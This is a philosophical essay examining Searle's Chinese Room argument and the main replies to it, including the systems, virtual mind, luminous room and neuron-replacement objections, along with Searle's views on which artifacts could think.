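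Searle sometimes described strong AI in a way that fits Hauser's reading. In *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of the 1984 book, he describes the extreme view as holding that the mind "is just a computer program". This identity claim is easier to refute than a claim of sufficiency alone. It implies both that whatever runs the right program has a mind and that whatever has a mind runs the right program, so it fails if either half is false. The man in the room counts against the first half. But "computers can think" would be true if even one computer thought, and that computer might think because of something other than its program.

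Hauser goes further in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He says that computers appear to think, and that if thinking turns out not to be essentially computation, the natural conclusion is that computers have whatever else thinking requires. This is much more contentious than his distinction because it assumes that intelligent behaviour is good evidence of thought even after we know that a program produces it, and Searle rejected that assumption.

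Harnad argues that the Chinese Room shows that thinking cannot be *all* computation, but "it certainly does not show that it cannot be computational at all". A mind might consist partly of running programs and partly of something else, such as the physical processes that connect a body's senses to the world. Harnad favoured a hybrid of this kind. He thought Searle claimed too much by turning attention away from computation and towards the brain, when many approaches combine computation with something else.

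This matches the tone of Searle's article better than its wording. Searle wrote that he saw no reason to think that programs contribute anything to understanding, but he also called it "an empirical possibility" that they do. A story Harnad tells supports this. In the 1980s he wrote a paper arguing that a running program could be part of an understanding system but not all of one, and he asked Searle to read it and recognise him as an opponent. Searle answered that reasonable people could disagree about some of its points, but that Harnad agreed with him on the essential one.

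Harnad also notes that strong AI, as Searle described it over the years, combines the beliefs that the mind is a computer program, that the brain is irrelevant, and that the Turing test is decisive. A valid argument against this combination shows that at least one of the beliefs is false, but not which. Someone could therefore accept Searle's argument and still believe that minds run a particular program, while giving up the belief that hardware is irrelevant. Harnad remarks that a computationalist who does this to save the theory has abandoned it. That seems right, but Searle's argument does not rule out the resulting view that the right program in the right hardware produces a mind.

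### Programs as explanations of understanding

Strong AI's second claim is that programs explain how people understand. According to Searle, its defenders say that when he understands an English story, he is doing the same thing as when he manipulates Chinese symbols, or perhaps more of the same. He found this incredible but wrote, "I have not demonstrated that this claim is false." He traced its appeal to the assumptions that someone could write a program with the same inputs and outputs as a native speaker, and that native speakers themselves run a program at some level of description.

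He was bolder in the article's abstract, which consists largely of numbered propositions. Proposition 1, which he assumes as an empirical fact, is that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. Proposition 2 is that running a program is never by itself sufficient for it. From these he derives proposition 3, that brains do not produce intentionality "by instantiating a computer program".

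If the brain produced understanding just by running a certain program, anything else that ran the program would understand too. The program would then be sufficient, contrary to proposition 2. Without proposition 1, the result could be empty, because someone who thought that an immaterial soul does the understanding could accept proposition 2 and see no brain process to explain.

Proposition 3 extends the result about programs to people. Even if neuroscientists found that the brain runs a particular program and could write it out line by line, they would not yet have explained why a person understands anything. They would still have to identify what the brain does that the man in the room doesn't when he runs the same program.

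Searle calls proposition 3 a strict logical consequence of the propositions before it. That is true only if "by instantiating a computer program" means "*solely* by instantiating a computer program". In everyday explanations, we often name a cause that is not sufficient. We say that a match lit because someone struck it, although striking a wet match does nothing. Similarly, proposition 2 would still be true if running a program were a large part of how the brain produces understanding and the brain's chemistry supplied the rest. Searle later added "solely". In the 1990 version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, brains do not produce minds "solely by virtue of running a computer program", and his reply to Maynard Smith also includes the word.

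In the body of the article, Searle admits that he has not refuted the claim that only extra symbol manipulation separates his English from his Chinese. Proposition 3 implies that this claim is false, because extra symbol manipulation can't be the whole difference if no program is sufficient for understanding. Perhaps he was considering only the example when he made the admission, but the whole argument when he wrote the abstract, including the general point that symbols don't get meaning from their shapes. Either way, he allows that programs could be part of the explanation of understanding, just not all of it.

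### Understanding and consciousness

In 2010, Searle added consciousness to the argument's conclusion. David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, objects that the 1980 argument does not directly support this. He suggests that understanding and consciousness might each exist without the other, and that a sophisticated robot might have the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog without understanding any language.

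The objection is strong in the case of consciousness because the man in the room is conscious. To show that running a program is not sufficient for understanding Chinese, Searle needed someone who runs the program and does not understand Chinese. To show in the same way that it is not sufficient for consciousness, he would need something that runs the program and is not conscious. At most, the man's case shows that the program does not produce one particular conscious experience, that of understanding Chinese.

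Searle thinks that understanding and consciousness are connected, but the connection he proposes does not imply that whatever fails to understand is unconscious. According to the encyclopedia, he appears to hold that a genuine mental state with meaning must at least potentially be conscious, which implies only that whatever understands must be capable of consciousness. The man in his thought experiment understands no Chinese, but he is conscious.

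Harnad argues that Searle's reasoning depended on consciousness from the beginning. Searle relies on the man's own report that he doesn't understand Chinese, which is decisive only if a person who understood would notice. A critic who believes in unconscious understanding can say that the man understands without knowing it. Harnad thinks this stretches the word "understand" too far, since someone who exchanged letters for a lifetime without grasping any of them would be more like a sleepwalker than a speaker of the language. If Harnad is right, Searle assumes that understanding is conscious in order to find out whether the man understands, but his conclusion is still not about consciousness in general.

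Searle gives another reason in the 2010 passage. Things that run the same program form a group, whatever they are made of, so describing something only as a member of that group leaves out what he calls the "biologically specific powers of the brain to cause cognitive processes". This reason applies to consciousness as directly as to understanding, but it assumes that those biological powers are what matter, which the room was not designed to test. His next example, that he would not come to understand Chinese by going through the steps of a program, is still about language. A reader could accept this and still hold that running the right program always produces consciousness of some kind.

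## Whether the thought experiment supports the conclusion

Searle's conclusion that running a program is not enough for understanding depends on a story in which a program runs and nothing comes to understand Chinese. Many of his critics accept that the man in the room does not understand it, but think that something else in the story might. Others object to the general principle he draws from the story, that the shapes of symbols alone never give them meaning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor later denied that the man runs the program.

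If any one of these objections is right, the Chinese Room does not refute strong AI. Strong AI could still be false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Some who reject Searle's argument also doubt that the programs he attacked will ever produce a mind.

### The man and the system

Strong AI's defenders did not always agree on what does the understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the title of a 1978 paper by Schank credits his group's computer with understanding, while the text credits the program, SAM. Searle put a man in the computer's place and asked whether the man understood. The most common objection, which Searle called the systems reply, is that he should have asked about the whole system, which understands Chinese even though the man does not. The man is only one part of that system, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock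 of Chinese symbols. He does the work of a computer's central processor, which nobody expects to understand stories on its own.

Searle thought that only someone in the grip of an ideology could believe that a man who knows no Chinese, together with some bits of paper, forms a system that knows it. He replied by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the symbols and does every calculation in his head. The man could then work outdoors, with the whole system inside him, and he would still have no idea that the story is about a hamburger. Searle concluded that the system does not understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of the man.

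This answers anyone who thinks that the paper or the room makes the difference. But the last step assumes that if a person does not understand Chinese, no part of him does, and parts can have properties that the whole lacks. For example, a man's corneas are transparent, although he is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a closer example from the philosopher Jack Copeland (2002). When we catch a cricket ball, modules in our brains solve tensor equations that most of us could not solve on paper. Copeland argues that something inside Searle's head might similarly understand Chinese although Searle does not.

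The cricket example shows only that this is possible. We can say that a mechanism solves equations without attributing a mind to it, but Searle was asking about the kind of understanding a reader has.

Ned Block and David Cole, who wrote the Stanford entry, both argue that the man would not become the system by memorising it. They compare the result to multiple personality, with one person in his head who speaks only English and another who speaks only Chinese. If this description is right, the English speaker's report that he understands nothing is true of himself but doesn't show that the Chinese speaker understands nothing.

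Cole also tried Searle's method on the brain. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing, which was mostly releasing neurotransmitters to its neighbours. The neurons would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understood English, but they would be wrong, since Cole does understand it. He concludes that we should not trust the intuitions of whatever carries out the steps. The comparison is limited because we already know that Cole understands English, whereas the only sign of understanding in the room is the answers, and the two sides disagree about what the answers show.

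Searle had considered a version of the two-people view in 1980, on which the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He replied that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He argued that the Chinese subsystem is just a part of the English one that shuffles symbols according to rules written in English.

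Searle's reply that the Chinese subsystem knows only that one squiggle follows another is not strong. That is what the *man* knows about the Chinese symbols. If someone asked in Chinese what a hamburger is, the answer would be as good as a Chinese speaker's. Searle may be right that no knowledge lies behind the answer, but he assumes that the subsystem can know only what the man knows, which his critics deny.

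Searle had a better point when he asked why anyone should believe that the Chinese subsystem understands. The only reason he could see was that the man's answers would pass the Turing test, and whether passing is enough to show understanding was one of the points in dispute. He therefore accused defenders of the systems reply of begging the question. Harnad agreed that Searle's argument works against this reply.

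Searle also thought that the reply would lead to absurd results. If having input, output and a program between them shows that a subsystem understands, then his stomach understands too, since it also runs programs in his broad sense. A defender can answer that strong AI requires the *right* program, and that no one has found a stomach running a program for Chinese conversation. Searle anticipated a similar answer, that the Chinese subsystem takes in information while the stomach takes in only food. He replied that the symbols are information only to the people who interpret them, and that people could interpret food as information if they wished. His objection thus depends on his view that whether something is processing information is up to an observer.

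Shaffer agrees with Searle that the usual forms of the systems reply beg the question. Whether they say that the man knows Chinese after all or that the room does, Shaffer argues, they simply assert that the right symbol manipulation produces understanding. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to *know* that the system understands. However, Searle claimed to have refuted strong AI, and someone who doubts the refutation needs to say only that the system might understand and that Searle has not ruled this out. If this modest reply succeeds, the room is no longer a clear counterexample to strong AI, though we still have no reason to think that any such system does understand.

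### A second mind

Some critics think it is also a mistake to look for understanding in the whole system of man, rules and paper. When Searle's article appeared in 1980, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher suggested that a running program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the system. This is now known as the virtual mind reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such minds to characters in a video game. One character may be clever and speak Chinese while another is stupid and speaks only English, though both run on the same console, which cannot have both sets of traits.

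This reply still applies if the man memorises the rules. If the program creates a separate mind when he works with paper, it could create one when he does everything in his head, and he would have no more access to it than before. John Haugeland objected that Searle was imagining what it would be like to consciously carry out the steps meant to produce *another* mind. How things seem to the man tells us only about his own mind. Tim Maudlin wrote in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to discount "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", or separate minds in the same physical system.

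Cole gave the most detailed version. He pointed out that Searle said very little about the conversation, though he wanted his conclusion to cover any program that could pass an unrestricted Turing test, not just Schank's. The people outside could therefore ask "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" or "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The Chinese answers would not give Searle's height, breakfast or politics, and none of his traits except his industriousness would affect them. So if running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, that mind is not Searle's, and his failure to understand Chinese does not show that there is no such mind.

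Cole then imagined one program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers express one set of memories, beliefs and desires, and the Korean answers a completely different set. The answers in each language include a denial of knowing any of the other. No single mind could both know Korean and not know it, so Cole argues that the evidence points to two minds. There is only one man and one system, so the two minds cannot both be identical to the man or both be identical to the system.

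The argument works if we already accept that the answers come from minds, but otherwise gives us little reason to accept it. A novelist can write letters from two characters who have never heard of each other and have contradictory opinions and memories, and we don't conclude that the letters come from two minds besides her own. Cole would say that she understands both letters, while the man in the room understands none of the answers. But that doesn't show that anything in the room understands, only that the man does not. Still, Cole's main claim is only that if the program creates understanding, the understanding belongs to someone other than the man. I think this is right, and it is all he needs to show that Searle asked the wrong person.

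Harnad dismissed virtual minds as a desperate resort to metaphysics and defended Searle in a 1992 exchange with Pat Hayes and Don Perlis. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (2002), who doubts on other grounds that computation can explain consciousness, imagined expanding the room to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing. He found it very implausible that a person's carrying out a program would bring with it a "disembodied 'understanding'" that has no effect on that person's own consciousness.

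Penrose's word "disembodied" is unfair, because defenders of the virtual mind reply think that the virtual mind depends on the physical process that runs the program, much as a video-game character depends on the console. He is right that the idea is strange, which is a reason not to believe in virtual minds without further evidence, but it doesn't show that they are impossible. The psychologist Christian Kaernbach reported in 2005 that he had tested the theory empirically, with negative results. It is hard to see how any test could settle the matter, since both sides expect the room to give the same answers.

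The virtual mind reply also requires defenders of strong AI to revise their claim. Searle described strong AI as the view that the appropriately programmed computer really *is* a mind. Cole argues that this cannot be literally true, whatever happens in the room. Some computers weigh six pounds and have stereo speakers, so if computers were minds, some minds would too. Defenders should instead claim that running the right program *creates* a mind. If the reply succeeds, the Chinese Room does not refute that claim, but the reply does not show that any program has ever created a mind.

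### From shapes to meanings

In the axiomatic version of the argument, Searle goes from the man in the room to the principle that syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics. He wrote in 1990 that "at one level this principle is true by definition", since formal elements have no intrinsic meaning and mental contents do. But this difference in definition doesn't show that syntax can't produce semantics. A seed is by definition not a tree, yet seeds grow into trees, and we learned that by observation.

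An early objection was that the symbols in the room do have meanings, because they are Chinese writing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Searle answered by distinguishing derived from intrinsic intentionality. Chinese writing has the derived kind, since it means something only because people give it a meaning, while a thought about a hamburger is about a hamburger whether or not anyone interprets it. The symbols get their meaning from the Chinese speakers outside the room, and that meaning does not help the man understand them. This seems right as far as it goes, since a parrot that repeats a proverb does not understand it just because the proverb means something.

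David Chalmers attacked the formal argument in 1996 with a parody about baking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The premises seem as good as Searle's, but people make cakes by following recipes, so the argument must fail somewhere. The first two premises are about the recipe as a text, while the conclusion is about someone following it. Written instructions are not crumbly, but following them can produce something crumbly. Similarly, the fact that a program on paper understands nothing doesn't tell us whether a machine running it understands anything.

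The parody shows that Searle's axioms alone do not establish his conclusion. But it does not answer the thought experiment, in which the man carries out the program and still understands no Chinese. Recipes also differ from programs in a relevant way. A recipe specifies its ingredients, so someone who goes through the steps with sand instead of flour has not followed it. Searle could imagine a program running in water pipes because a program does not specify what it is made of. He can therefore say that the cake is crumbly because of the flour and butter, and that a program has nothing corresponding to them.

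Chalmers would have to show that understanding, unlike crumbliness, depends only on how a thing's parts interact and not on what they are made of. He separately argues for something close to this by imagining a brain in which digital circuits gradually replace the neurons. Without that argument, the parody leaves strong AI unrefuted but doesn't support it.

Daniel Dennett made a similar point in 1987 about running programs. A program lying on a shelf cannot cause anything, not even an addition. When a machine runs it, the program affects which physical states of the machine lead to which others. Searle thought that reorganising a mindless thing in this way could never give it a mind, while Dennett held that programming "is precisely what could give something a mind". But Dennett also thought it unlikely, as an empirical matter, that the right sorts of programs could run on anything but human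 brains. Someone can therefore agree with him about what programs do and still expect that no electronic computer will have a mind.

Margaret Boden (1988), another early critic, argued that programs are not pure syntax, because a program makes a machine do things. These effects give the program "a toehold in semantics", although this meaning is causal and falls short of the way a word stands for an object. An instruction that turns a pixel red might mean something like "turn red" to the machine. It is harder to see how this would extend to a word like "hamburger", which the machine can process without ever interacting with a hamburger. But Boden claims only a toehold, and she is probably right about that.

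The Stanford entry makes the same point about causes with a toaster. If we let a light square stand for 0 and a dark square for 1, we can describe a toaster as a device that rewrites 0s as 1s. Nobody sees a philosophical problem in how it gets "from syntax to breakfast". The toaster browns the bread because it is hot, not because we can describe it in terms of symbols. Cole argues that if computers ever have states with meaning, the meaning will likewise come from causes and not from syntax.

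Philosophers have proposed several ways in which causes could supply meaning. On one approach, a state inside a computer represents kiwis because of its connections to other states, such as those for "bird" and "flightless". If that is enough, a program could supply all the connections needed, and strong AI might be true. On another approach, the state must be connected in the right way to actual kiwis. Searle's narrow conclusion would then be correct, because two computers could run the same program when only one had ever had contact with kiwis. Many people who think computers could understand hold a theory of this second kind, and so agree with Searle that the program alone is not enough.

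Searle granted in 1980 that a running program has causal power, but only the power to produce its own next stage. In his view, anything else the machine can do is due to its physical make-up, which a different machine running the same program could lack. His critics can accept all of this and still maintain that understanding consists in producing the next stage in the right pattern. The disagreement is over whether a pattern of causes can be enough for understanding, and Searle's axioms do not settle it.

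### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?*, say that the axiom about syntax is already carrying "90 percent of the weight" of Searle's conclusion. They allow that the axiom may be true, but say that Searle is in no position to know that it is. To show this, they invent an argument against James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

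1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. Light is essentially luminous.
3. Forces alone neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it.

In a thought experiment that supports the third step, a man stands in a dark room and pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves and so should produce light, but the room stays pitch black. It seems inconceivable that anyone could make light just by moving forces around.

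The third step is false, and the darkness is misleading. The man moves the magnet too slowly by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, so the waves are far too long and weak for human eyes. Maxwell could have insisted that the room was full of light too feeble to see, but the Churchlands suppose that an audience in the 1860s would have laughed at him. His best reply would have been that the experiment showed nothing either way, and that people needed to find out whether electromagnetic waves behave as light does. The Churchlands recommend the same reply to Searle's argument, because we know as little about understanding as people then knew about light. They add that Bishop Berkeley could not imagine how waves in the air could be sound, and that other clever people could not imagine how lifeless matter could make up living things.

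The parallel is persuasive about how much we can learn from a case that *looks* like a failure when we have no good theory of what success would be. It does not depend only on the room being slow, an objection Searle regarded as irrelevant. It also fits strong AI more closely than Searle allowed when he complained that the Churchlands had mistaken strong AI for the claim that computers *might* think. Maxwell claimed that electromagnetic waves *are* light, so there must be light wherever there are such waves, just as strong AI says that thinking is nothing more than running the right program.

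The weakness of the parallel is that electromagnetic waves are physical things with properties for scientists to discover. In the same issue, Searle warned against thinking of syntax as something physical that, like electromagnetic radiation, "might have as yet unknown causal powers". Anything can serve as a 0 or a 1, so he thought there was nothing more to find out about what 0s and 1s can cause. The Churchlands could answer that researchers would be studying running machines, not abstract symbols. But then whatever they discovered might be due to the machines' physical make-up, which would not help strong AI.

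If the Churchlands are right, the axiom is unproved, and Searle loses his general reason for thinking that no program could be sufficient. They still agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, and they were not defending strong AI. They thought that classical AI, which relies on rules for manipulating symbols, had poor prospects because it failed at tasks that brains do quickly and its machines differed from brains.

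Shaffer reaches a similar result by imagining a world just like ours, except that its laws of nature allow meaning to emerge from sufficiently rich systems of syntax, as liquidity emerges from large numbers of molecules. In that world, a man could follow a rule book and understand nothing because his system of symbols was not rich enough, even though a richer one would have given him understanding. So the man's failure does not by itself prove that syntax is never sufficient. Shaffer adds that, for all Searle has shown, our own world may be like this.

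Searle stipulated that the man can have any program, so he could answer that the man would not understand Chinese even with the richer one. But this again relies on trusting what we imagine about a program that nobody has seen. He could also answer that in Shaffer's world the program produces understanding only with the help of a special law of nature, and so not by itself. This is less convincing, because every cause produces its effects with the help of laws of nature.

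### Whether the man runs the program

In 1980 Fodor agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having the beliefs of the brain's owner. He thought the program also needed the right causal connections to the world. By 1991 he had a different objection, that a thing runs a program only if each symbol is the proximate cause of its effect, with nobody in between. In the room, a man looks at a symbol, consults the rule book and does as it says. Fodor concluded that the room does not run the program that a Chinese speaker's brain runs, and is therefore irrelevant to whether anything that did run it would understand Chinese.

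Searle called Fodor's objection perhaps the most desperate of "all the zillions of criticisms" of his argument. He said Fodor was claiming, without argument, that the man fails to carry out the program's steps precisely because he sets out to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports both sides of the exchange.

Searle seems to be right that the man runs the program, since it would be odd to say that Turing's human computers were not running the programs they followed. Still, Fodor was entitled to define a narrower version of strong AI, which requires the program's steps to cause one another directly, and the man would not be a counterexample to that version. But if we replace him with cogs or transistors to meet Fodor's condition, no one inside can tell us whether he understands Chinese. Searle's test could not be applied to this version of strong AI, so the thought experiment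 doesn't show whether it is true.

The philosopher Mark Sprevak (2007) asked whether the man could run every program. In 1938 Turing described imaginary machines, called O-machines, that can do things no person could do by following rules with pencil and paper. If the brain is such a machine, no rule book would let the man do what the brain does, and the Chinese Room cannot refute the theory that minds are O-machines. This would not rescue strong AI as Searle defined it, because that is a claim about the programs ordinary computers run.

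### Intuition and the philosophers' vote

In his commentary on the 1980 article, Ned Block wrote that the argument "depends for its force on intuitions that certain entities do not think". He thought that evidence can override such intuitions, and that we may have to revise our concept of understanding if some computers and human beings turn out to belong to the same natural kind. Steven Pinker makes the point with a science fiction story in which aliens find that human heads contain meat and cannot believe that we think.

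Searle's argument uses two intuitions, and this objection does not affect them equally. The first is that the man does not understand Chinese. Anyone can check this by imagining a page of rules for a language they don't know, and it is about as secure as anything we know about our own minds. The second is that nothing else in the room understands Chinese, which nobody can check from the inside. When Searle says that a man plus bits of paper could not understand, he is relying on how silly the idea sounds. He told the Churchlands that his argument "has nothing to do with common sense", but this is much easier to believe of the first intuition than of the second.

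Larry Hauser doubts even the first step, that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. He accuses Searle of reasoning like Descartes, who wrongly inferred that he could exist without his body because he could clearly imagine doing so. Searle similarly concludes that he understands nothing because "it seems to me quite obvious" that he doesn't. Hauser says that people who understand a language normally know that they do, but it doesn't follow that they always must. If he is right, we can't be certain that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle loses his counterexample, though this wouldn't show that the man does understand Chinese.

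Searle could accept that people are sometimes wrong about themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his maxim "always insist on the first-person point of view", and he identifies having intrinsic intentionality with being conscious of it. On that view, a man who has no experience of understanding Chinese doesn't understand it. Dennett thinks Searle is confused here, because he has perhaps shown that syntax does not give anyone *consciousness* of meaning, but takes this to show that syntax does not give meaning. Dennett's distinction is useful, though Harnad's complaint about stretching the word "understand" applies here too.

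Most philosophers share the intuition that the room does not understand. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, summarises the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world on 100 questions, including "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). According to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a blog post about the results, 67% answered that it doesn't understand and 18% that it does.

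The survey question is about the room, not the man, so the result is evidence that the systems reply is unpopular. It doesn't measure how many philosophers accept Searle's argument. The Churchlands, for example, thought the argument fails but agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and a philosopher who shares their view would vote with the 67%.

The same survey gives some evidence that many philosophers take a position of this kind. SelfAwarePatterns reports that 33% were functionalists about consciousness. Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of the role it plays, whatever the thing that has it is made of, and Searle meant his argument to count against them too. Even if everyone who said the room understands was a functionalist, they would make up only a little over half of the functionalists. The two questions may not have had exactly the same respondents, but the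 gap is large enough to suggest that many functionalists are unwilling to say the room understands and remain functionalists anyway. Someone who says the room doesn't understand can also accept that a future AI could be conscious, since a different machine or program might have what the room lacks.

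## Which artifacts could think, on Searle's account

Searle thought an artifact could think if it had causal powers like the brain's, meaning whatever brains physically do to produce mental states. In his view the room lacks these powers, but he saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build a machine that has them. Many readers have taken him to hold the stricter view that only a living brain can think, and some of his own sentences suggest it.

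### Propositions 4 and 5

The abstract of Searle's 1980 article starts from two propositions: certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, and running a program is never sufficient by itself. In proposition 4, Searle writes that any mechanism able to produce intentionality "must have causal powers equal to those of the brain". In proposition 5, he writes that engineers could not create intentionality just by designing programs, and would have to duplicate the causal powers of the human brain.

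Searle calls proposition 4 a trivial consequence of proposition 1. If "equal" meant that a thinking thing must be able to do everything a brain does, proposition 4 would not follow from proposition 1, which says only that brain processes are enough for intentionality, not that they are required. Falling off a ladder is enough to break a leg, but people also break their legs skiing.

Proposition 4 is trivial if "equal" refers only to the power to produce intentionality, since anything that produces intentionality must have that power, as brains do. Searle's 1984 book, *Minds, Brains and Science*, compares this with car engines. If a petrol engine drives his car at 75 miles an hour, any diesel engine that does the same must have at least as much power, but it need not burn the same fuel or work the same way. His later versions of proposition 4 also say "at least", so an artificial mind could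 have powers that brains lack.

Proposition 5 mentions the *human* brain, but Searle can't have meant only human brains, since proposition 1 covers animals as well. "Duplicate" is also easy to misread as requiring a copy of the brain. An artifact could duplicate the brain's causal powers without copying the brain, just as an engineer can duplicate the power of a petrol engine without copying the engine.

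A defender of strong AI can accept proposition 4 and say that the power that matters is the brain's ability to run the right program, which a computer running the same program also has. Only proposition 2 rules out this answer, so proposition 4 does not count against computers unless the Chinese Room argument succeeds.

### Martians and photosynthesis

Near the end of the article, Searle asks what he has when he understands English that he lacks with Chinese. He says that, as far as anyone knows, he understands English because he is an organism with a certain biological (that is, chemical and physical) structure. Under certain conditions, this structure can produce perception, action, understanding and learning. He holds that only something with the power to produce these could have intentionality, but adds that other physical and chemical processes might produce the same effects. For example,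 Martians might have intentionality even if their brains were made of different stuff.

Searle calls this an empirical question, like whether something with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's could photosynthesize. Biologists can investigate that because they know what photosynthesis does. Some salt-loving microbes capture light energy with another pigment, retinal, but don't use that energy to make sugar from carbon dioxide. Whether this counts as photosynthesis depends on whether we mean capturing light energy or making sugar, but we can measure both. Intentionality is harder to look for because we have no agreed way to measure it.

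Searle's Martian example shows that he did not think a mind needs neurons like ours. Martians would presumably be alive, though, so the evidence that he thought a mind could exist without life is his 1990 remark that, for all anyone knows, people might make a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes.

Searle did not claim that only biological brains can think, but people still attribute that claim to him. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) describes Searle's "ultimate retreat" as biological naturalism, the view that understanding requires "the specific causal powers of biological neurons". Searle did call his view of the mind biological naturalism, but he did not think that only neurons could have the relevant powers.

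Choi replies that intelligence does not depend on material, because a good definition of it should give the same value to the same computation whether it runs on paper, in silicon or in neural tissue. But Searle could agree that silicon might understand and still deny that everything carrying out the same computation does. Choi's reply addresses a different view, that only neurons can understand. Choi also defines intelligence by a system's outputs relative to the length of its description, and sets consciousness aside, so a high score would not settle whether a system understands in Searle's sense.

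### Lactation, stones and water pipes

On the last page of his article, Searle writes that intentionality is a biological phenomenon, as likely as lactation or photosynthesis to depend on "the specific biochemistry of its origins". On its own, this sounds as if a mind must have the brain's chemistry, and it is the strongest evidence for that misreading.

But Searle also uses photosynthesis as an example of something that a different chemistry might be able to do. The two passages are consistent if he means that intentionality depends on having a suitable chemistry, and that more than one may be suitable. Batteries depend on their chemistry, for example, yet both lead-acid and lithium batteries work. Searle uses the lactation passage to contrast chemistry with programs, since nobody expects to get milk by simulating lactation on a computer.

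Searle also denies that water pipes, wind, stones or toilet paper could have intentionality, because they are "the wrong kind of stuff". In the same sentence he says that only something with the same causal powers as brains can have it. His objection is therefore that they lack these powers, not that they aren't alive.

It is less clear how Searle knows that water pipes lack the causal powers needed for intentionality. The Chinese Room can't show this, because the man in it is made of the right kind of stuff. If it is an empirical question whether Martian brains can produce intentionality, the same should be true of water pipes, however confident we are of the answer. Searle could reply that we understand plumbing well and have seen no sign of such powers in it, whereas we know nothing about Martians. That is a good reason to doubt that pipes think, but it doesn't come from the Chinese Room.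 His case against strong AI doesn't need the claim about pipes, since the man alone is meant to be a counterexample.

These passages are consistent with the ones about Martians and artifacts, but Searle encouraged the misreading by stating his guesses about materials as firmly as his conclusion about programs. His wording was still ambiguous in 2010, when he wrote of the brain's "biologically specific powers", which could mean either powers that brains have or powers that only brains can have.

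### Silicon and the many mansions reply

Searle's distinction between a program and the physical make-up of the machine running it applies equally to a chip that thinks, though the 1980 article does not mention silicon.

Suppose a new kind of chip understands Chinese while running a certain program, and engineers then move the program to a set of water pipes. If the chip understood because of its physical make-up, the pipes might give the same answers without understanding them. In that case, the program could still have contributed to the chip's understanding, but it wasn't enough by itself. Searle can therefore accept that a silicon machine might think, and even that it might need a program to do so, while denying that the program alone would make it think.

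In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle called it empirically absurd to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons, but said that nobody could rule it out without investigation. Someone could reject this prediction about chips and still accept the Chinese Room argument.

The many mansions reply starts from a similar thought. Its proponents at Berkeley objected that Searle's argument assumes AI is only about analogue and digital computers, which just happened to be the technology available at the time. They expected engineers eventually to build devices with whatever causal processes intentionality needs.

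Searle held that brains produce minds through certain causal processes, so he had to accept that a device with the same processes could think. His only objection to the many mansions reply, which predicts that such devices will eventually be built, was that it replaces strong AI's precise claim about programs with one that nobody can test.

The complaint is fair, but engineers who want to build a thinking machine have no particular reason to care whether its program is what makes it think. Searle accepts that they could succeed in principle. Their success might not explain the mind, though, because someone who copied a brain neuron by neuron could make a thing that thinks without knowing which of its features made it think.

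### What the causal powers are

The main objection to Searle's positive view is that he never says what the causal powers are. He says only that brains have them and that they produce intentionality, and he leaves the rest to science. So we can't use proposition 4 to tell whether a particular artifact thinks. To apply it, we would already have to know whether the artifact can produce intentionality, which is what we wanted to find out.

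Searle's best defence is that people can know something has a power long before they know how it works. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years without knowing that it produces carbon dioxide. They could have said, correctly, that any substitute must be able to raise dough as yeast does. Baking powder can raise dough without being alive, so a baker who guessed from yeast that only living things could do this would have been wrong.

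A baker can tell that baking powder works by watching the dough rise, but Searle does not accept the corresponding test for minds, which would be to see whether an artifact behaves as if it understands. This makes his view unhelpful in practice, though not false. The only artifact he definitely says could think is one with a nervous system sufficiently like ours, and he doesn't say how similar it must be. He had no way of telling a builder whether the copy would need hormones, a blood supply or a body.

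The objection does not affect his conclusion about programs. If the man in the room runs the program and nothing understands Chinese, the program is not enough for understanding, even if nobody ever finds out what else a mind needs. However, a critic who thinks something other than the man might understand can fairly complain that Searle has not said what it would lack.

### Replacing neurons with chips

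Zenon Pylyshyn, who suggested the pigeon computer, raised another difficulty in his commentary on the 1980 article. He imagined replacing the cells of someone's brain, a few at a time, with chips programmed to give the same outputs for the same inputs. The remaining neurons would receive the same signals as before, so the person would carry on speaking as usual. Pylyshyn thought that on Searle's view, the person would eventually stop meaning anything by the words, which would become just noises that the circuits caused.

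This is supposed to be hard to believe, because replacing one neuron surely doesn't destroy anyone's understanding of English, and it is difficult to see why replacing the thousandth or the billionth would. If understanding faded gradually, the person would still insist that nothing had changed.

In his 1992 book, Searle described three things that might happen if doctors gradually replaced a person's brain with silicon. The person's mental life might continue as before. It might shrink away while the body went on behaving normally, so that a patient going blind would hear his own voice say he could see a red object. Or the mind might survive while the person lost control of the body. Searle thought only an experiment could tell us which would happen.

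If the mental life did continue, this would not establish strong AI. Unlike a desktop computer running a simulation of neurons, the chips send real signals to real cells at the right moments. They might produce understanding through these physical effects, in which case they would have the causal powers Searle meant. To support strong AI, we would also need to know that the same program would produce understanding in a machine without those effects.

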